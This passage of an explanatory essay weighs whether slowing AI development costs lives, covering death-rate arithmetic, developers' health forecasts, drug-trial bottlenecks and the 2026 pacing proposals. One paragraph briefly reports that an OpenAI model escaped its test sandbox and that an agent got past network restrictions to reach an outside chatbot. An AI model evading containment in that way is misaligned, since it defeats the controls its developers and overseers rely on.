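# Does slowing AI cost lives? Forgone benefits as the price of precaution

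## The argument that delay costs lives

The cost-of-delay argument is an objection to slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents say that advanced AI will cure diseases, raise incomes and protect people from other dangers, so slowing AI would delay those benefits. On this view, some patients would die who would have lived if a cure had come sooner. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called such deaths a form of murder, but the argument doesn't depend on that accusation.

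Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. AI will bring large benefits.
2. Slowing AI postpones those benefits by a comparable time.
3. The postponement counts as a harm at full weight: a life lost because help came late matters as much as a life lost any other way.
4. The harm exceeds what the extra time buys.

All four premises must hold before it follows that slowing AI does more harm than good, and they need quite different evidence. The size of the benefits depends on what AI developers promise, how much of that leads to longer lives, and how much AI adds to economic growth. Whether slowing AI delays the benefits depends on bottlenecks. Clinical trials take years no matter how good the chemistry is, and some cures may not need the newest general models. Whether the lost benefits deserve full weight is an ethical question. It depends on whether withholding a rescue is as bad as killing,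 whether unidentified future patients count as much as identified ones, and whether people not yet born count too. The last premise compares the losses from waiting, including losses to dangers that AI could have reduced, with whatever reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe the wait achieves, so it needs numbers for both.

Critics can rarely refute a premise entirely. More often they lower the estimate it contains, and because the estimates are multiplied together, a few modest reductions can turn a huge projected death toll from delay into a moderate one.

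### Compared with what?

In economics, the opportunity cost of a choice is what people give up by not taking the best alternative. Measuring it requires a counterfactual comparison between what happens after the choice and what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose a family's old boiler burns $300 of gas a month and a new one would burn $200. The family waits a month to order the new one so that someone can check the chimney first. They pay $300 for gas that month, but the delay costs them only $100, the difference between the two bills. If the only fitter in town has no free day until March, ordering in February instead of January costs them nothing. Whether the delay is sensible also depends on how likely a hurried installation is to fill the house with carbon monoxide.

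The same three corrections apply to AI. First, the relevant losses are the ones AI would have prevented, which may be far fewer than all the losses that occur. Second, the busy fitter represents everything else that slows the path from a new model to a patient. The pass-through is the share of a delay in AI that becomes a delay in a benefit. It is 1 if delaying AI by a month delays the benefit by a month, and 0 if another bottleneck would have held the benefit up anyway. Third, the carbon monoxide represents the catastrophe that the delay is supposed to make less likely.

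### 170,000 deaths a day

Most versions of the argument rest on the number of people who die every day from all causes, which is about 170,000, or roughly 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses the daily figure to describe what happens if humanity forgoes superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but leaving the disease untreated carries a small risk every day, and that risk accumulates. He then models the best time to launch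 superintelligence, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

As a count of deaths, the number is fine. As a measure of what delay costs, it is a ceiling. A rough formula shows why:

deaths due to delay = 170,000 × *d* × *p* × *r*

Here *d* is the number of days by which AI arrives late, *p* is the pass-through, and *r* is the share of all deaths that the postponed benefit would have prevented. The full 170,000 deaths a day applies only if *p* and *r* both equal 1, meaning that each day's delay in AI research postpones the benefit by a full day and that the benefit is an end to all deaths everywhere at once. In his hopeful scenario, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Even then, around 15,000 people would still die each day in a world of some eight billion, though he considers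 the assumption conservative.

Less generous assumptions give a much lower figure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, half of any delay passes through, and AI arrives 30 days late. The formula then gives 255,000 deaths, a twentieth of the 5.1 million at the ceiling. Deaths on that scale would be terrible, and the error in the larger figure is no reason to dismiss them. But a much smaller gain in safety would justify the delay.

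The daily death toll also gives the wrong idea of who a pause would harm. Suppose a treatment would reach patients in 2040, and a one-year pause in 2027 moves it to 2041. The people who die during the pause would have died anyway, because the treatment would not have arrived in time for them. The pause harms people who are ill around 2040. The 170,000 people who die on a given day of the pause are therefore not its victims, even if the eventual losses turn out to be of similar size.

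The harm from delay could be greater than this figure, which includes only deaths and not the pain and poverty of people who survive. The figure is also based on today's death rate, which could rise in a new pandemic or major war that better AI might have helped prevent.

### The dispute of 2026

The argument became more urgent when people who build AI began asking for ways to slow it. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch and later 1,386, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the option of slowing down to exist but, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.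 In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company tests models, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI announced another pause on 25 September, after an agent got past network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot outside, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

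Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had meanwhile argued in his own name for slowing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and argued that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November he outlined a law to that end in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His position shows that some people who are optimistic about AI also want to slow it. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his own father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. He rejects a full stop partly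 because he expects such large benefits. He disagrees with those who want more speed about the harms and benefits of a modest delay.

### What "slowing AI" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from people attributing the losses from one policy to another. Only a permanent ban would forgo the benefits of the most advanced AI forever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Other proposals set an end date. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay would be much the same as a ban for an 85-year-old patient but not for a 25-year-old, so the losses from a long delay depend heavily on who is waiting.

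A temporary pause halts the training or improvement of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general models and the research that produces their successors. Models already on the market can stay in use. The same Beijing newspaper, 北京商报, reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's public service for developers kept running through the September pause. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models also remain available during its delay. A chemist who uses one of these models to screen drug candidates loses nothing on the day the pause begins, but there is a loss later if the next model would have found something that this one misses. Bostrom also warns that a pause presented as brief may become a permanent ban, or that work may move to less careful developers. A ban would make the delay far longer than promised, while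 a move to less careful developers would mean the world gives up benefits without getting the safety it expected.

Pacing means that frontier AI keeps improving, but more slowly. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, defines it as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Some who fear catastrophe find this far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only sane course is to stop. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he revised that figure to 85. If Häggström is right that the plan slows AI too little to improve safety much, then it would also delay few cures, so it can't cause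 millions of deaths.

Longer testing before release delays a model that already exists. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, in the words of its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The public waits for a finished tool during such a delay and loses almost all the good the tool would have done in those first weeks, though work on its successor can continue.

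Limits on particular uses are narrower still. A rule against helping anyone design viruses might hold up some vaccine research but would not affect tutoring or cancer screening. Anthropic's new waiting period is a limit of this kind. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The rule does not stop a hospital from using the model in the meantime. It is also a form of pacing, since it slows the loop in which AI helps build better AI.

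The length of a measure is a poor guide to the delay it causes. Amodei's proposed law would impose a longer wait of the same type, 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. It is much shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

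By contrast, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low, and all these results come from one group's model of a process nobody has yet observed from start to finish. Still, they show that the length of a pause can differ greatly from the delay it causes in AI. Multiplying six weeks by 170,000 assumes that six weeks without pretraining delays AI by six weeks, and that a six-week delay in AI delays every cure by six weeks.

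## What AI developers promise and how the promise supports speed

The claim that AI will bring large benefits comes mainly from the people who build it. Amodei makes the fullest case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what the world might look like if everything goes right. He calls his forecasts guesses, and they depend on "powerful AI", which did not exist when he wrote. He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks and can run laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after such a system exists.

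### The compressed century

Amodei rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. To find a position between them, he borrows the economic concept of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He thinks people should likewise ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

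He lists five constraints on how much AI can speed up progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and researchers often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has too few accelerator results to choose between its many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and institutions slow progress, including the rules for clinical trials. Physical laws set absolute limits. He expects all the constraints except physical laws to loosen over time, for example if AI helps biologists develop cell experiments that replace slow animal ones.

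His case for biology rests on a small number of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that they could come ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. From this he concludes that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could deliver a century of progress in one year,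 because some experiments would still have to follow others.

The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks. The idea was available for 25 years, but so were many ideas that would have failed, and researchers usually need slow experiments to tell which ideas will work.

Another problem is that inventing tools faster may not speed up the rest of biology. Suppose new tools account for half of progress, and AI makes only that half ten times as fast. If the two halves add together, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and ten years deliver 55 years of progress. But if every advance needs a new tool followed by an equal stretch of ordinary work, biology moves only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years deliver 18. Amodei answers that the rest mostly follows from the tools, and that AI would also do the ordinary work, as a "virtual biologist" who designs experiments and directs the people or robots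 who run them. His forecast therefore requires AI to speed up nearly everything biologists do, which is a stronger claim than that it will have brilliant ideas. He expects AI to speed up clinical trials too, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and weak effects take huge studies to detect.

These are his main forecasts for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives:

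- **Infections:** reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease.
- **Cancer:** cases and deaths both down by 95% or more, with some rare cancers left over.
- **Inherited disease and Alzheimer's:** prevention of most cases, though existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse.
- **Mental illness:** cures for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction.
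- **Lifespan:** a doubling, to about 150 years.
- **Poor countries:** perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest, and in a "dream scenario" developing economies grow by 20% a year.
- **Peace and democracy:** no strong reason to think that AI favours them by its nature.

Amodei says he used no rigorous method for the medical forecasts, and some arithmetic supports this. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. Fifty to a hundred years at that pace would cut them by 64% to 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. For lifespan, he points to the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. As he acknowledges, that came mostly from preventing early deaths, many in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different task. He adds that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within the decade, they might not know it yet.

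### Promises with dates

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offers more dates and less argument. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, thought robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and forecast that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. Earlier in 2025, in *Three Observations*, he wrote that people could imagine curing all diseases, and that in a decade perhaps everyone would be able to accomplish more than the most influential person could in 2025. Nobody can check the first claim, which is about what people can imagine, and it is hard to say what would fulfil the second.

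OpenAI's later plan is easier to test. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported that the company believes internally that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers. Their other goals, to speed up science and the economy and to give everyone on Earth a personal AI, have no deadline.

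Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins. He ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, until August 2026 and still runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that designs drugs with AI. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, based on an interview from April 2025, reported that he believed the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He also thought AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. He was more cautious in words quoted by VentureBeat: "one day maybe we can cure all disease." By June 2026, others had dropped this caution. Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, introduced him as someone who believes AI will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade.

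Hassabis has also described a slower path, in which a golden era of discovery follows a shakeout of 10 or 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). When he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind, he told staff that improving human health should be AI's most important use and that it was time for AI to prove its value, for instance by helping to cure cancer. His message, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), gives no date for a cure.

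| Promise | Who made it, and when | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that find novel insights | Altman, June 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Robots that do real-world tasks | Altman, June 2025 ("may") | End of 2027 |
| AI doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 ("may") | March 2028 |
| Cures for most major diseases | Amodei, September 2026 ("could") | 2031 to 2036 |
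| The end of disease within reach | Hassabis, in CBS News, April 2025 ("could") | 2035 |
| Abundant intelligence and energy | Altman, June 2025 | 2030s |
| A golden era of discovery | Hassabis, in Lichtenberg, February 2026 | 2036 to 2041 |

The promises AI developers expect to meet soon are about AI itself. Their promises about health, which give the cost-of-delay argument most of its moral force, are for the 2030s, so anyone deciding in 2026 whether to slow AI won't yet know whether those promises were met.

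### From the promise to the pace

Altman's *Abundant Intelligence*, a post from September 2025, uses AI's possible benefits to argue for building faster. He writes that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on Earth a personal tutor. If computing power is scarce, he argues, people will have to choose between the two, and nobody wants to make that choice, "so let's go build." He wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. The post treats a shortage of computing power as the only obstacle to a cure and doesn't consider whether building faster could make anything worse.

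If the promise is true, it is a strong reason to hurry. Suppose powerful AI makes biology ten times as fast, but it arrives a year late. During that year biologists make one year of ordinary progress instead of ten, which leaves them nine ordinary years behind. Making that up at the faster pace takes about eleven months, so each later cure arrives about eleven months late, and the pass-through is 0.9. On this most hopeful picture, a one-year delay in AI makes patients wait nearly a year longer for cures, not a decade.

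Amodei believes something close to this picture and still wants to slow down. His reasons for wanting speed are personal. He recalled in November 2026 that he started out as a biologist hoping to treat diseases that had affected him and his family, and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up that work. His father died of a disease that became curable soon afterward, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He wrote about both in the same September essay in which he calls for a slower pace.

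He is conceding a lot when he says he thinks an extra year or two is worth having. His father died only a few years before the cure came, and that gap is not much longer than the delay he accepts. If the delay also holds back medicine, some patients will die shortly before a cure for their illness arrives, as his father did.

Amodei gave part of his reason in 2024, when he wrote that market forces would bring many of AI's benefits anyway, unless the risks derailed everything, while people could do a great deal to change the risks. Effort spent on safety therefore achieves more than effort spent on hurrying. By September 2026 his estimate of the benefits had not fallen, but he had come to think that extra time would be more useful. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In his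 view, current models can teach them a lot, and progress has become much faster since about the summer.

Earlier in 2026, Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* accused Dario Amodei of arguing for acceleration in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January essay on AI's risks, which ends with the words "We have no time to lose." Amodei expressed the same hopes for medicine in that essay and in his later, explicit call to slow down, so those hopes can't settle the question of pace by themselves.

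In his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also separates the pace of AI from the pace of its benefits. He wants binding safety rules for the most advanced models and faster approval for drugs that AI helps invent. If regulators can cut a year from drug approval, patients could regain some or all of the time they lose to slower AI development.

Other people share these hopes but favour caution. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when safety work falls behind. Pachocki went further in September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no laboratory has solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, predicts enormous progress in a very short time and argues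 for slowing down because society will need time to adapt to it.

### Who gains from the promise

People who forecast great benefits from AI often make money from building it. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer* noted that Altman's post about cancer followed the announcement of a huge infrastructure project. In the same post, Altman described more computing power as "the literal key to increasing revenue." Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026 to develop its technology and move its first drugs towards trials. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), the investors included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, who had called deaths from slowing AI a form of murder.

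Even Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours growth and technology and takes Altman's essay seriously, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches." Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay, despite its warnings, also read as a way to position his company. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do, and worries that they lead to motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want.

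Amodei anticipated the objection in 2024, when he explained that he and Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from the risks. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", investors' slang for praising what one already owns.

But AI developers' financial motive for promising benefits doesn't make the promises false. A drug company profits from a drug whether or not it works, so regulators look at trial results rather than advertising. Similarly, whether Amodei's tenfold estimate is right depends on whether ingenuity or experiments hold biology back, not on his motives. People without a frontier model to sell have reached similar conclusions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that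 AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and gives this as a reason to start preparing for the problems that would follow.

The objection is stronger where readers can't check the argument. Few people can judge whether biologists could make discoveries like CRISPR ten times as often, so they have to rely partly on the forecaster's judgement, and a forecaster who gains from optimism deserves less trust on that point. Amodei's call for slowing gives him some credibility because it could reduce his company's sales, but doubt remains because a leading company can also gain from rules that hold back its rivals.

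### Promises that have fallen due

A better test is to look at earlier promises, the oldest of which is that computing would transform biology. Amodei concedes that the mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who moved into biology over the last 30 years did well but fell short of the transformation people first hoped for. AlphaFold is the main exception. Working out the shape of one protein could take years, but CBS News reported that the model predicted the shapes of 200 million in one year.

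Turning that success into medicine has taken longer than Hassabis expected. He had hoped Isomorphic's first clinical trials would begin by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to 刘 (2026), in *谷歌系公司拿下AI制药最大单轮融资*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic was still reporting preclinical results, which come before any tests in people, though it may still meet the new date. Other firms have AI-designed drugs in trials, but none had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

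Drug company executives can be much less optimistic about time. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* news page reported in November that the chief executive of Novartis, a large Swiss drugmaker, expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade. That would be a great improvement, but still much slower than the months or weeks Hassabis mentioned. Some of the gap may come from the two men measuring different things. AI could design a molecule in weeks, but the drug could still need years of testing.

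Developers' predictions about AI itself have been more accurate. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that find novel insights, and AI now produces original results in mathematics. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he still thought it might be only one or two years away. His earliest date has therefore slipped by at least a year, though he had called 2026 only a possibility.

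Amodei's dates for the cures have barely moved. In October 2024 he wrote that, if powerful AI came quickly, his whole list of medical advances might become reality in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he gave 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases, which leads to the same range. But the first forecast included about two years for powerful AI to arrive, and the second includes almost none. If powerful AI is still a year or two away and the cures take 5 to 10 years after that, they would come between about 2032 and 2038.

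Isomorphic's target date for its first trials slipped by a year while AI developers were working as fast as they could. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by six weeks, less than an eighth of that delay.

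## From a better model to a longer life

A model that arrives six weeks late may delay a new drug by six weeks, by a few days or not at all. The delay depends on which step between the model and a prescription is the bottleneck. Rentosertib, an experimental drug for a deadly lung disease, illustrates these steps. AI helped invent it from the start, and it has now reached the last stage of human trials.

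### How a drug gets to patients

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis slowly scars the lungs, and no current treatment reverses it. Work on a drug usually begins with a target, such as a protein that helps drive the disease. Insilico Medicine, which invents drugs with AI, used its software to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and then generate molecules to block it. Its scientists tested the molecules in the laboratory and in animals. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, they took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company chooses for formal safety studies.

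That is faster than the industry norm of three to five years given in *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an average of 13 months for the company's own projects, against 2.5 to 4 years elsewhere. On these numbers, AI saves between one and a half and three and a half years, though *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that such figures come from the industry itself.

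The human trials have gone much more slowly. In phase 1, researchers gave the drug to 78 healthy people to check that it was safe. They published the results of phase 2a, the first test in patients, in June 2025. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in phase 3 had taken a dose. The 15 months in between are nearly as long as the company spent finding the target and designing the drug. McTiernan (2026) reports in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and follow them for 52 weeks to see how fast their lungs decline. Even if all 320 had started on the first day, the full results couldn't come before September 2027.

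AIAIAI.FYI lists typical figures for each phase, which it credits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Stage | People | Main question | Time | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

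Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 6 drugs in 100 get through all three phases. BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, counted trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that only 52% of drugs passed phase 1 and 58% passed phase 3. But its overall rate was similar, with about 8 in 100 drugs that entered phase 1 winning approval.

Drugs also take longer than the sum of their phases, because companies need months between phases to analyse results, raise money and recruit patients. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and BIO's average from phase 1 to approval was 10.5 years.

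After approval, companies still have to manufacture the drug, and health systems have to pay for it and find the people who need it. This can take longer than the trials. The FDA approved sofosbuvir, the basis of today's highly effective cures for hepatitis C, in December 2013. The World Health Organization estimates that hepatitis C still killed about 240,000 people in 2022.

So far, then, AI has mostly shortened the work that comes before phase 1.

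### Whether AI-designed drugs fail less often

AI could also help by designing drugs that are more likely to work, which might matter more than designing them quickly. If twice as many drugs passed phase 2 and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many medicines.

Rentosertib's early results are encouraging but limited. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 people in each group. The trial mainly tested safety. In the drug groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Serious problems caused by the treatment were rare, though some patients stopped taking it, most often because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea.

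The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 ml in the placebo group. A difference of almost 120 ml would be big enough for patients to notice, but the groups were so small that chance could still explain it. A rough calculation from the ranges Xu and colleagues give for each group puts the true difference anywhere from slightly below zero to about 245 ml.

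Early results often don't hold up in longer trials. In 2025 the American company Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug it had found with AI to treat a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up failed to confirm promising results from early scans.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts results across companies. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded, which is well above the usual rate. Of the 10 that had finished phase 2, 4 succeeded, which is about normal. With so few drugs, a true success rate anywhere between 12% and 74% could have produced the phase 2 result. Still, the pattern makes sense. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is well made, and software has become good at designing molecules. Phase 2 tests whether hitting the target helps patients, and predicting that requires understanding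 the disease.

The AI-assisted drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment owned by the Japanese company Takeda. It beat a rival drug in a phase 3 trial (Taylor, 2026, *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*), and the FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*). People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Since psoriasis rarely kills anyone, approval would help patients but reveal little about how many lives AI can save.

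### The critical path

In project management, the critical path is the sequence of steps that determines when a project finishes. A delay to any of these steps delays the whole project, while other steps can run somewhat late without affecting the finishing date. How much a delay in AI would delay a cure therefore depends on whether AI is on the critical path to that cure.

A delay in AI can do harm even if trials are slow. Suppose AI designs a drug and eight years of trials follow. If the AI comes a year late, the trials start and finish a year late, so the pass-through is 1. It would still be 1 if the trials took twenty years. Trials lower the pass-through only if the drug would have had to wait for a place in them anyway.

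Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach the whole world. This is a good reason to expect the benefits late, but it isn't enough to show that delaying AI would do little harm.

If a drug would have waited *q* months for a trial and AI delays its discovery by *d* months, then:

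pass-through = (*d* − *q*) / *d*, or 0 if *q* is larger than *d*

Take a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, or 50,000 a month. Suppose that AI will lead to a drug that prevents all of these deaths, and that AI arrives 12 months late.

If discovery is the bottleneck, hospitals are ready to test the drug as soon as it exists. With no queue, the pass-through is 1, so patients get the drug 12 months late and 600,000 people die because of the delay.

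If trial capacity is the bottleneck, the drug might have waited 9.6 months anyway for trial sites, staff and patients. The one-year delay then holds it up by only 2.4 months, so the pass-through is 0.2 and the delay causes 120,000 deaths. If the wait had been longer than a year, the delay would have caused none.

A drug that prevents half of the deaths would halve both totals. Under the formula, short pauses also seem to do less harm per month than long ones, because a two-month queue would absorb all of a six-week delay but only a sixth of a one-year delay.

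Delay does more harm in real queues than this suggests. While the AI drug is late, hospitals use its place to test something else, which may be less likely to work. If the AI drug has a 12% chance of success and its replacement has 8%, that place produces a third fewer cures on average. Regulators and hospitals would also move a real breakthrough to the front of the queue, so the drugs that would save the most lives would have the least waiting time to absorb a delay.

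### More ideas than scientists can test

Nobody has measured how much medicine gains from better AI models, but recent surveys give some idea of where the bottleneck is. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

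Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that about 44% of the scientists thought their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work.

The researchers recruited scientists for the survey through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and the answers are impressions. The answers also cover many fields, and a hypothesis waiting for a laboratory is at a much earlier stage than a drug waiting for patients, so the survey is only indirect evidence that trial capacity is scarce. But Google sells AI to scientists and has little reason to exaggerate the technology's limits. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes validating the coming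 wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

Anthropic's economists reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), they analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's model, Claude, and then modelled what would happen if AI did every part of research that isn't physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in this model, output would rise 15- or 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three- or fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Even if everyone used today's AI, chemists would produce about 1.4 times as much.

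A three- or fourfold speed-up is far less than the tenfold one that Anthropic's own chief executive forecasts for biology. He expects AI to direct laboratory robots, while the lower estimate assumes that people still do the physical work, so the difference depends largely on how soon laboratories can automate their experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that this is possible mainly for some kinds of chemistry and is much harder for experiments involving animals.

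Higher output doesn't always mean earlier results. With ten times as many hospitals, researchers could test ten times as many drugs at once, but each 52-week trial would still take 52 weeks.

Even so, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics who use ChatGPT, found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may well be right, since a bottleneck can slow the gains from AI without eliminating them.

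### AI that doctors already use

Some medical AI reaches patients without going through drug development. Software that reads scans or advises doctors still needs testing, but hospitals can start using it much sooner than a new drug.

The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in which Swedish researchers studied breast screening in about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read each of them, and a second read only the riskiest. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and did 44% less reading.

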